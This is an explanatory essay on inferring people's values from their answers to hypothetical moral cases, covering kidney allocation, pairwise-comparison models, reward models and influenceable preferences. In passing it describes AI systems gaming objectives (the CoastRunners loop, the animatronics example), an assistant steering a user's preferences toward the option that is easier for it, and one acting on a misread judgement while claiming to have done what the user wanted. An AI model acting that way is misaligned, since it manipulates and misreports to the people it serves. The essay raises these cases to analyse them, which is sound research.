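# Inferring a person's values from how they reason about hard hypothetical cases

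## Learning values from answers to imagined cases

Value learning is the attempt to build a computer system that infers what a person values and acts on the result. The system can draw on the person's conduct, instructions, or ratings of its work. It can also use the person's answers to questions about imagined cases, such as which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, or whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid a collision. Many people reason their way to an answer when such a question is difficult, and a system can record their reasons with the answer. It is less clear what the answer and the reasons are evidence of, and when a system may treat the answer as one of the person's preferences.

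### Why a system would learn values

The alternative is for programmers to write the values down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses an example to explain why this tends to go wrong. Programmers train a recogniser of positive human emotions on faces, voices and body language, then have a powerful system produce as many of those emotions as it can. The top-scoring plan is to manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, because the goal rewards happy-looking, human-shaped objects whether or not they are people. Banning animatronics would not fix this, since the system would find another way to score highly, such as directly manipulating the pleasure centres of human brains.

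*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a real case in which developers trained a program to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The program went round in circles, collecting points without ever finishing the race.

Soares's proposed solution borrows from image recognition. Programmers can train a recogniser to find cats in videos using labelled examples, even though nobody can write a formal criterion for a cat. A value learner would likewise generalise from outcomes that people had labelled as good or bad. Much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the examples. If the labelled outcomes include happy people and suffering people but no animatronics, nothing in the data rules out animatronics, and whoever assembled the examples may never notice the gap.

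### Why designers ask about imagined cases

A hypothetical is a described case that a person judges without facing it. Designers use hypotheticals because real behaviour, as Gabriel points out, is informative only about choices that people actually face. It is therefore a poor guide to emergencies, which are rare and may matter a great deal morally. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the more general point that even if a system correctly interprets everything a person does, that person will never have shown any attitude toward a large number of outcomes. Waiting for the real case can also be expensive or dangerous. For example, a designer cannot stage two kinds of collision to learn how a driver ranks them.

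Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrated the point with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Suppose a learner is unsure whether a person is a consequentialist, who judges by the outcome and would divert the train, or a deontologist, who thinks it is wrong to harm one person to save the others. Both would make the same choice when one of the tracks is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group, so labels from these common situations don't help the learner distinguish the two hypotheses, however many it collects. It can tell which is right only from the rare situation in which the train is heading for the larger group and there is someone on the other track.

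Their program, ReQueST, composes such situations instead of waiting for them. It trains several models of the user's objectives and looks for imagined behaviour that the models rate most differently, for the user to label. It also looks for behaviour that the models rate very highly, in case the rating is a mistake, behaviour they rate very low, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far. In a simple navigation task, the program learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent trained on its results never entered one. Agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. However, the users in these experiments were simulated and could always give an answer. The designers also had to make the program favour realistic cases, because with no weight on realism it could produce cases that a person would be unable to understand.

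The questions that best distinguish one set of values from another are often hard cases, in which considerations the person takes seriously favour different options. This is a problem for a learner, because the most informative answers may be the ones the person is least confident about.

### What a preference is

Here, a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. In ordinary speech, as Hausman (2012) notes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, to prefer something can mean to enjoy it more, to judge it better, to favour it (as in racial preferences in hiring) or simply to choose it. Hausman argues that economists mostly mean, and should mean, a total comparative evaluation, which takes in every consideration the person thinks relevant. For example, a politician may dislike public health care on ideological grounds but want to strengthen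 it on electoral grounds. The politician has a preference in this sense only after deciding how to weigh these considerations against each other.

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The definition matters for value learning because a choice can be misleading evidence of a preference if the preference is an evaluation, but not if it is just a pattern of choice.

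Preferences also differ in how an observer gets at them. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* gives short definitions:

- A stated preference is one that a person expresses.
- A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's choices.
- An idealised preference is one that the person would hold with perfect information and judgement.

People may not state their preferences honestly, and the phrasing of a question can sway their answers, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns. Revealed preferences include choices people make out of addiction or ignorance, and many different sets of values fit the same behaviour. Nobody can observe idealised preferences, so someone has to construct them by correcting the preferences people show, and Gabriel notes that the method is then no longer strictly empirical.

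An answer about an imagined kidney patient is a stated preference, because no patient gains or loses by it. But since it takes the form of a choice, it may reveal more than a description of one's values would. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent to choose on their behalf. The agent, a language model, predicted 74% of a person's choices in 13 new pairs when given only their earlier choices, and 71% when given only their written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The gap nearly disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions instead, so people seem to have difficulty putting their preferences into words. This may not apply equally to imagined moral cases, because the difference was small, real money was at stake, and a taste for risk is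 simpler than a view about who should live. Still, people cannot always describe the preferences behind their choices, and participants were not significantly better than chance at picking which of the two agents would serve them better.

### One kidney, two patients

One kidney is available. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from it and has waited 1 year. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited 7. Who should get it?

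The example is a cut-down version of the questions that Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put to participants online. Their fictional patients also differed in, among other things, obesity, the number of elderly dependents and the hours they could work after a transplant. Researchers call a question of this form a pairwise comparison. To get from a person's answers to a description of the person's values, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option receives a score, and the difference between the scores fixes the odds of choosing one over the other:

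log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = score(A) − score(B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and the logarithm is the natural one. Solving for the probability gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

In the kidney case a score is a weighted sum of the patient's features. Take a person whose weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.2 for each year waited:

- score(A) = 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2
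- score(B) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4

The difference is −0.2, so P(A) is 0.45. B is slightly ahead because this person gives a year on the waiting list as much weight as two extra years of life, but the model still predicts that they will choose A 45 times out of 100.

A learner works in the opposite direction, starting from the recorded choices and searching for the weights that make them most probable. Boerstler and colleagues did this separately for each participant. The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both weights leaves the exchange rate between waiting and years of life unchanged but lowers P(A) to 0.40, because larger weights also describe a more consistent chooser. This method assumes that people choose the option that is better by their own values, except for random mistakes that become rarer as the gap in scores grows. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues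 (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people's departures from the best choice are often systematic. For example, changing how a question is framed pushes many people in the same direction.

A near tie such as 2.2 against 2.4 is a hard case in the model's sense. Boerstler and colleagues measure difficulty by the gap between scores, and their participants most often changed their answers between sessions when the scores were close. But the gap doesn't measure whether considerations conflict. If the weight on years gained is raised to 0.5, P(A) rises to 0.98 and the case becomes easy by the model's measure, even though the long wait is still a reason to choose B and the person may feel drawn to B because of it. Two identical patients produce an exact tie without any conflict between considerations.

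### Where pairwise choices have gone

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues reported in 2018. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants said what an autonomous vehicle should do in dilemmas where some people would be sacrificed for others. Other researchers worked on ways to combine the preferences of many respondents. In 2020, Freedman and colleagues used elicited preferences to design tie-breaking rules for kidney exchanges.

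The same formula is used on a much larger scale to train language models. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the marked pairs, where σ is the function above that turns a difference in scores into a probability. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the language model toward responses that score well. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this as the standard approach and notes that newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw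 score as an absolute utility. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the annotators' marks as judgements made under instructions and time pressure, in which a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

### What a recorded choice leaves out

Suppose two people both choose A. One thinks that years of life matter most and that waiting also gives a patient some claim, and so gives each year of life a weight of 0.15 and each year of waiting a weight of 0.05. The other thinks it is wrong to rank patients by how long they will live, and gives that feature no weight. This person also reasons that someone who has held out for seven years can probably hold out longer, and so gives each year of waiting a weight of −0.2. The difference in scores is 1.2 for both people, so both choose A with probability 0.77, even though they hold opposite views about waiting.

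More questions would expose this disagreement. If both patients stood to gain 10 years, the first person would lean toward the one who had waited longer and the second would favour the newcomer. But further comparisons help only with features the designer has listed, and Keswani and colleagues note that respondents may use information the researchers do not have. Respondents may also reason in ways that a plain weighted sum cannot represent, such as following if-then rules or letting one feature change the importance of another, as when dependents count for more if the patient is young.

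Some differences in motive would not show up in the comparisons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The ranking is the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure, but the two motives lead to different choices once the pressure ends. A learner that has stored only the ranking has no basis for expecting the change.

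Fitting a formula to people's choices also discards their doubt. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants took between 7.5 and 7.8 seconds on average over three comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 8.8 and 9.8 seconds over three that divided them. Response time is a rough sign of hesitation, but the fitted formula ignores it. The calculation includes only the fact that the person chose A, whether they answered instantly or agonised over it. A learner may later estimate from the fitted weights that the case was close, but that is a guess at the person's doubt based on their other answers.

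The loss is clearest for someone whose choices do not fit on a single scale. *Preferences* describes a person comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments who prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of such cycles among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and adds that real data often violate them. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when the assumptions fail, fitting the model yields the closest approximation that the model allows. If the person faces each pair of boxes equally often, that approximation gives all three boxes the same score and each choice a 50% probability, so the fitted model can't distinguish someone with a definite reason for each choice from someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

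A person's reasons could supply part of what is missing. A reasoning trace is the record of what a person says or writes while working out or defending an answer. In the kidney case, it might show that the person counted B's wait against B, or changed sides twice before settling. It might also contain a sentence such as "B has waited long enough, it is only fair", which gives a consideration and its direction but expresses what the person thinks is right, not what they want. The question invites that reply because Boerstler and colleagues asked which patient *should* get the kidney, not which one the participant would give it to.

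## Whether a reasoned conclusion is a preference

To get from an answer such as "patient A" to a preference, a system has to make an inference. Written out in full, the inference has six premises:

1. The conclusion ranks the options for this person.
2. A ranking of imagined options carries over to real ones.
3. The person would give the same answer again.
4. One settled attitude lies behind the answer.
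5. The reasons the person gives are the ones that produced the answer.
6. Reasoning brought the answer nearer to what the person values.

So a system may treat the answer as the person's preference.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Someone might pick patient A every time a researcher asks but choose differently when two real patients are waiting. Someone else might have a firm and lasting view about kidneys and make up the reasons for it afterwards.

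### What each use of an answer requires

A system that only predicts a person's choices needs the answer to be repeatable and to carry over to real cases. The reasoning doesn't have to improve the answer, because people who talk themselves into a choice they will regret still make that choice. The person doesn't need a settled attitude either, as long as the system can predict what they will decide when the choice arises. The system doesn't even need premise 1. If people who say that A ought to get the kidney later choose A nine times out of ten, the statement is a good predictor whatever attitude it expresses. The stated reasons have to be the real ones only if the system uses them to predict choices in new kinds of case.

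Acting for the person is more demanding. When a system chooses between treatments for someone who is unconscious and can't object, the person's earlier answer to a hypothetical case has to rank the options, apply to the real situation and be more than something they made up when asked. If a new treatment has appeared since, the system must extend the answer using the reasons the person gave, so those must be their real reasons. If reasoning led the person away from what they value, the system would do better to follow their first reaction. But someone who has explicitly told the system which treatment to choose has authorised that choice, even if they reasoned badly.

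Premise 1 sets the wrong requirement for a rule that will bind many people, such as a hospital's policy on kidneys. The hospital wants to know what respondents think the policy should be, and people can sincerely support a policy that they would hate to be disadvantaged by. Respondents' answers still have to apply to real patients, and the hospital has more reason to trust answers that reflection has improved. Random wavering matters less because it tends to average out over many respondents. The accuracy of the stated reasons matters if the hospital uses them to extend the policy to new cases.

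Premises 2 to 6 are largely testable by experiment. Premise 1 is about what the answer means, and repeating the question can't settle that. A person can answer "A" a hundred times and mean each time that A has the better claim to the kidney, without wanting A to get it.

### Five things an answer can report

When both patients are strangers, it is hard to tell which attitude "I would choose A" expresses, because most of the possible attitudes favor the same patient. They favor different patients if patient B is the respondent's brother.

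The respondent might still be reporting a preference, having taken everything into account, including the brother, and ranked A's getting the kidney higher. But the answer is more likely to be a moral judgement, a belief about what ought to be done. The respondent can sincerely believe that A ought to get the kidney, because A would gain twice as many years, and still badly want the brother to get it.

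"I would choose A" can also be a prediction. The respondent may expect to sign for A because colleagues will be checking for favouritism. That prediction could be correct even if the respondent neither wants A to have the kidney nor thinks A has the better claim. Or the respondent may be answering according to a rule they endorse, such as that hospitals should always favour the patient who gains the most years, while hoping that somebody will make an exception.

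Lastly, the respondent may give an answer because it follows from an argument they cannot fault. Someone has argued that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, that patient A would gain more years, and that when a patient joined the waiting list is a matter of chance. The respondent finds no mistake and says "A", but still feels that seven years of waiting must count for something.

Arguments can lead people to conclusions far from anything they would do. A well-known example comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. It starts with a million people whose lives are excellent, at 100 on a scale where lives above 0 are worth living. The first step raises them all to 101 and adds a million other people at 1. This seems to be an improvement, because the original people are better off and the new lives are worth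 living. The second step puts all two million people at 52. This also seems to be an improvement, because the average rises from 51 to 52 and the inequality disappears. It follows that two million people at 52 are better than one million at 100. Each repetition of the two steps, in the same proportions, doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.52. After ten rounds there are about a billion people at 0.14, whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

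Suppose someone accepts every step and says, "I would choose the billion." But they would not vote for a policy that led there or give money towards it, and they don't want anyone to bring it about on their behalf. The statement is false as a prediction, and it is hard to see how it could be a preference. They might endorse the principle that a world with more total welfare is better, but that is a standard for comparing worlds, and they may well reject it as a rule for governments. The statement could be a moral judgement, if they believe they ought to promote the larger world and think themselves too selfish to do it. However, the argument concerned only which world is *better*, and many people deny that there is a duty to produce whatever is best.

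The most cautious interpretation is that the person cannot find the mistake in the argument, which is weaker than believing its conclusion. The argument relies on three claims: that the additions are an improvement, that the levelling is an improvement, and that a series of improvements must end in something better than the starting point. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, with independent doubts, should be only about 51% sure that all three are true. A reasoning trace can help here by showing whether the person wrote "I can't see what's wrong with this" or "this is what I want".

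### Rankings, and rankings of rankings

If a preference is a total evaluation, as Hausman holds, then a partial evaluation, which ranks options by a single criterion, does not satisfy premise 1. Only a total evaluation determines what the person chooses, barring a mistake in carrying out the choice.

A moral judgement is then a partial evaluation until the person has weighed it against everything else. With two strangers there may be little else to weigh, so the judgement that A ought to get the kidney is probably also the respondent's total ranking. There is much more to weigh if the respondent's brother is on the list. The person who accepted the population argument has compared the worlds only by the considerations that the argument raised. Hausman notes that a total evaluation takes more thought than a comparison of enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes. One such mistake would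 be to ignore considerations that the argument didn't raise.

*What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects this account and argues that economics doesn't need the kind of explicit definition of preference that Hausman seeks. That may be right for a science that aims to predict choices, since prediction doesn't require premise 1. But a system that acts for someone needs to determine whether its recorded ranking leaves out something that matters to that person.

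The economist Amartya Sen thought that economists used a single preference ranking for too many purposes. *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two ways in which people depart from self-interest. If the respondent chooses patient A out of concern because the thought of A's death would make them miserable, that is sympathy, since their own welfare is involved. If the respondent would feel no worse but thinks it wrong to pass A over, and is ready to do something about it, that is commitment. With commitment, what people choose can differ from what is good for them. Sen wrote that a person must be "a bit of a fool" to have no use for such distinctions and to rely on one ordering for every purpose.

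Another economist, John Harsanyi, had already described each person as having two rankings of the options, one ethical and one subjective. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen objected that this gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict, and proposed that people also have a ranking of their rankings. For example, someone who prefers lamb may wish they preferred the vegetarian dish. They rank "vegetarian above lamb" higher than their actual ranking, and may choose the vegetarian dish for that reason.

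Hausman's approach would put all of this, including commitments, into one total ranking, but the ranking would then no longer track the person's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that preference cannot be strongly linked to both choice and welfare, because people's choices also reflect their concern for others and their moral ideas. A system that follows a total ranking exactly may therefore leave the person worse off, as it would if the respondent's commitment to fairness outweighed the brother's life.

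Sen's structure is useful for the population case, where a refusal to act might be weakness of will or might show that the person never ranked the larger world higher. A researcher could ask whether the person wishes they were someone who would act on the conclusion. An addict who wants the drug may wish not to want it, and that wish is evidence of values that the addict's conduct does not show. If the person is instead relieved that they would never act on the population argument, they neither prefer its conclusion nor wish they did. This test depends on what the person says. Sen accepted this because he thought observed choices were not enough and that the evidence for commitment had to include introspection and discussion.

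### What lies beneath a ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct their orderings of options from reasons, and that many of these reasons involve concepts, such as honesty or health, that both describe a thing and evaluate it. A system that stores only the ordering loses the reasons and the concepts they involve.

Sometimes a person has no preference ordering to store. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the person can give one, but premise 1 will be false of that answer.

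They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then combines the results into an ordering as far as possible, and then decides what to do. "I would choose A" can mean different things depending on which stage it comes from. "A ought to get it" may be the result of a single standard in the first stage. A preference exists only after the second stage, and a prediction of one's own conduct is about the third. The person with the population argument has applied one standard, total welfare, and has not yet combined it with any other. If a trace mentions only one side's considerations, the same thing may have happened.

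This is a good objection to storing rankings without reasons, but a weaker one to premise 1. Hausman agrees that people with conflicting partial evaluations have to construct a total one, and a ranking that someone has constructed is still theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Designers would then need to collect people's endorsements of rules instead of their preferences. But people can also endorse a rule only because they cannot answer the argument for it.

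In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) tries to identify values themselves rather than preferences. Sotala objects, among other things, that the concept of preference treats whatever a person picks as what they favour. In a test called Less Is More, for example, children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and receive the treats from the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, despite understanding the rule. An observer who inferred preferences from pointing would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

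Another complaint is that a bare preference gives no guidance when the world changes. American law traditionally gave landowners control of all the space above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it hardly weakened the landowners' position and made a new kind of travel possible. A system that had recorded only people's preference for unlimited ownership, and not their reasons for it, could not have inferred that the change would be acceptable.

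Sotala's own definition draws on reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. People form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and come to value those situations for their own sake. The brain may record this value partly as a good or bad feeling attached to the concept. On this definition, human values are mental representations that carry such feelings, which vary with circumstances. For example, rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes but start to like them when short of salt.

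If this is right, a conclusion that doesn't move the person emotionally is poor evidence of a value, which fits the population case. But a learner using this definition could discount too much, because people may feel very little about a billion strangers and still believe, on reflection, that those lives matter. Sotala presents the emphasis on liking rather than wanting as a preliminary conjecture.

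If values underlie preferences, people can also be wrong about their values. Someone may spend ten years wanting to run a restaurant, open one and find that they dislike almost everything about it. Their values need not have changed, because they may have been wrong about them from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers can interpret answers to questions about preferences either as verbal behaviour or as reports on the person's own mind. An answer can be false only if it is a report. So even a sincere "all things considered, I want A to get it" is the respondent's best estimate, and a system that acts on it should allow for error.

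### Asking a better question

An obvious reply to much of this is that the ambiguity lies in the question. As Hausman observes, English speakers ask about preferences in several different ways, and in a restaurant the difference rarely matters. A designer who cares about it can ask for one attitude at a time:

| Attitude | Asked about the kidney | Asked about the two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Taking everything into account, which patient do you want to get it? | Taking everything into account, which world do you want there to be? |
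| Moral judgement | Which patient ought to get it? | Ought people to bring about the larger world if they can? |
| Prediction | If you had to sign the form tomorrow, whose name would you write? | Would you vote for a policy that led to the larger world? |
| Rule | Should every hospital favour patients like A? | Should governments aim at the highest total welfare? |
| Unfaulted argument | Do you believe the conclusion, or can you just not find the mistake? | Do you believe the conclusion, or can you just not find the mistake? |

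In an experiment reported in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science graduate students considered how an AI assistant should handle a request. The researchers told them to think of a default assistant that would serve many kinds of people, rather than one tailored to themselves. Without that instruction, a student could reasonably have described the assistant they wanted for themselves.

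The reply works well for the brother, since someone who believes that A ought to get the kidney but wants B to get it can say both when an interviewer asks both questions. But people may still interpret a clearly worded question differently. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), annotators who compare a model's responses have to interpret the user's request, match it to broad principles such as avoiding harm, and decide which principle takes priority when two conflict. Two annotators given the same instruction can therefore choose the same response while applying different rules.

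The wording of a question helps least when the person has just followed a persuasive argument. If asked which world they want, all things considered, they may sincerely name the larger one because they aren't thinking of the considerations against it at that moment. Asking what they would be willing to do to bring that world about, or whether they would want to be the sort of person who did it, would give better evidence.

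### Moral judgements under the name of preferences

Researchers who collect moral judgements often call them preferences. Keswani and colleagues say that their "moral preferences" could also be called judgements, but they keep the word "preferences" to match the computer science literature. They describe these preferences as views about the right thing to do, as opposed to self-interested preferences. But the mathematics is the same for both kinds, and the option with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

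This does no harm if the model is used only to predict moral judgements about new dilemmas of the same kind, which is one of the purposes Keswani and colleagues have in mind. It becomes a problem when other researchers reuse the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) draws on a dataset of more than 200,000 "pairwise preference judgments" by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. It fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model to the judgements of each of 2,387 annotators and calls the results that person's preferences. Another of its datasets is the Moral Machine, whose participants said what *should* happen, but fitted weights don't show whether a person was answering that question or stating a preference.

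The loss matters when someone combines many people's answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey that asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. That result is informative about what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show that they think such a model would be good all things considered, including the legal and moral objections.

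A judgment can also be mistaken for a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the annotators who help train language models usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would want as users. When 600 people out of 1,000 want the same outcome, choosing it at least disappoints fewer people, but when 600 judge a response harmless, they may all have overlooked the same harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this can happen when most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination.

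A system that mistakes an individual's conclusion for a preference may act against them based on their own words. The respondent who said that A ought to get the kidney gave an honest opinion about fairness. An assistant that recorded it as a preference could withdraw the brother's application and note that it had done what the respondent wanted.

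## What a hypothetical question can reveal, and what it can change

Suppose the respondent's answer does express a preference for giving the kidney to patient A rather than patient B. Both patients are imaginary, and premise 2 is that the respondent would have the same preference if the patients were real. This premise could be false because people choose differently when something is at stake. It could also be false because the question itself changed the respondent's view, so that the answer describes their view just after questioning better than their view when they later face the choice.

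### Judgements nobody has made yet

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes step by step what a question brings out of a person. He starts by observing that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, but could state their preferences about either if a friend asked.

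People think about a situation using a mental model, which Armstrong treats as a list of properties that can take different values. In his example of gossip, the properties are which friends are sleeping together and what the other friends believe about it. A piece of gossip fixes a few of these properties and leaves the rest open, so it corresponds to all the possible worlds in which it is true.

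Within the model, the person judges one description to be better than another. Armstrong writes this as a function J(s, s′), which is positive if the person thinks s is better and negative if they think s′ is better. Its size is the strength of the preference. Swapping the descriptions reverses the sign:

J(s, s′) = −J(s′, s)

A person's judgement about a hypothetical case is incomplete because they have compared only a few pairs of descriptions, perhaps only one. For example, someone who values honesty might think it worse for a friend to be deceived about an affair than to know about it, without having a view on the affair itself.

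Something has to bring the model to mind, such as a question, an email or an item on television, but the person doesn't have to reply as long as they think about it. Each possible intervention leads to a model and a judgement, and the complete map from interventions to judgements is Armstrong's raw material for working out what someone prefers. Nobody could ask all the questions, so a learner would have to estimate the map. The map would also contain contradictions. For example, "Who should get the kidney?" might make a respondent think about years of life, while "Whom would you turn away?" might make them think about the family of the patient who dies.

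Many questions, such as whether someone likes jazz, only retrieve an answer the person already has. Armstrong calls these zero-step hypotheticals. A one-step hypothetical poses a problem the person has never faced, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Asking one is a small first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but it doesn't require imagining a wiser version of the person.

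Premise 2 is easy to believe for zero-step questions, because the person had the preference before anyone asked and will probably still have it afterwards. Hard cases are often one-step questions, where the person may have had no ranking until the question produced one. A reader called Avturchin raised this problem with Armstrong. Someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random, stick to the answer to stay consistent, and later think of reasons why it had to be right.

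Armstrong replied that one-step questions partly reveal preferences and partly force choices. He expected the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to ordinary questions, but not to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. He said the later rationalising didn't matter because nobody would actually ask all these questions. That is a good defence of the map as an ideal, but it doesn't cover a system that asks a real person the question, because that person may later rationalise the answer they gave.

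More basically, Armstrong treats judgements within mental models as preferences by definition. He and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone prefers, so a learner needs some assumption of this kind. On this view, a person's answer to a hypothetical question expresses a preference rather than a forecast, so their later conduct can't refute it. But their mental model still has to fit the real situation. Armstrong would therefore give less weight to judgements about extreme cases, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's usual concepts may not work in those cases.

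### The price of a violin

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines repeatedly asking someone, in varying words, how much they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary widely around a mean of about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the question (accurately) describes the violin as handmade. The mean is the obvious estimate of the person's true valuation, but it averages over these differences.

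Suppose that ten morning answers average 5, eight midday answers average 5.5 and two evening answers average 8. The mean of all 20 is 5.5. If the learner treats the evening as under-represented and weights each time of day equally, the estimate rises to about 6.2. It might instead treat one time of day as most representative of the person. It would also have to determine whether the person really values handmade objects or just likes the sound of the word "handmade". The prices alone don't determine these choices, and the person's views about their own preferences are relevant to all of them.

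Armstrong thinks that in practice a learner could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. If it had watched the person value other things, it could still use what it learned to adjust the answer. Suppose it asks once, in the evening, and the person answers "8". If this person's evening valuations are usually about 45% above their average, the learner can correct the answer to 5.5.

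Another reader had objected to the sign rule for J on similar grounds. A person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, which seems to break the rule. The reply was that the preference depends on circumstances, so the two days' choices are not between the same options. The reader accepted this as sensible but worried about what else a learner would miss if even a choice of fruit had a hidden condition. The worry is reasonable, because a learner that can add conditions after the fact can explain away any contradiction. A condition such as "in the evening" is therefore worth having only if it also predicts new answers.

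### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong's research agenda is to combine these partial preferences into a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A system would group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person has not considered. For example, not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The system would then put the preferences on a common scale, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and add them up. Opposing preferences often allow a compromise. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for instance, could do charity work and play violent online games.

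Preferences about preferences, like the wish to prefer the vegetarian dish, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose the respondent's concern for years of life favours patient A with a weight of 3, and their concern for waiting time favours patient B with a weight of 2. The sum favours A by 1. If the respondent also wishes they cared less about how long people have left to live, and the system therefore halves the first weight, the sum favours B by 0.5.

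Someone who reasons through a hard case may draw on several partial preferences before answering. Armstrong calls the result a composite preference, as opposed to a simple one, which comes from a single model. The reasoning trace is valuable because it can show the partial preferences behind the answer. For example, "A would live longer, but B has waited" contains two partial preferences, and the final answer, "A," shows how this person combined them.

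Charlie Steiner liked this plan better than most proposals for value learning, but thought it left too much of the difficulty to steps nobody had worked out. To extract a partial preference, a system may need to recover the mental model behind it, which could require a general understanding of how people think. Steiner was also wary of relying on meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

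Armstrong answers in part that the method only has to be adequate. He hopes the choice among the many ways of combining preferences won't matter much, as long as each avoids disaster. A strong preference against killing everyone, for instance, would count heavily against any result that involved it. This may work for catastrophes, which conflict with many of a person's preferences at once. It is less reassuring for hard cases, where the considerations are closely balanced. In the kidney example, changing one weight changed who got the organ.

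### How asking changes the answer

Armstrong requires the questioner's intervention to be short and to be the first within a short period, such as a week. He wants to get close to "an unvarnished initial reaction" and to stop an AI from changing the person's values when it should be reflecting them. He warns that longer interactions can create more extreme preferences, including new ones. The danger is greater if the questioner will be judged by the same preferences it is measuring, since it can then gain by changing them.

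These limits are a problem for anyone who wants reasoned answers, because asking a person to think at length means intervening for longer. A commenter on the violin example questioned whether the later answers were the tainted ones, since people usually expect their opinions to improve with thought. Premise 6 addresses whether they do. But in a long conversation, a person's own thinking can improve their opinion while the questioner's influence makes it worse.

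Carroll and colleagues analyse this kind of influence in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Researchers often model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process, in which each action takes the world from one state to another and earns a reward. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward also depends on θ, which stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs or emotions. The reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can be good under one value of θ and bad under another, and the AI's actions can change θ.

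Suppose an assistant finds option A easy to carry out and option B difficult, and the user currently wants B. If the assistant's reward depends on what the user wants at the end, it can gain by asking questions that lead the user to want A instead. A designer could prevent this by basing the reward on what the user wanted at the start, but then the assistant would have to keep pursuing B even if the user changed their mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found that all risked either allowing undesirable influence or being too cautious to be practical.

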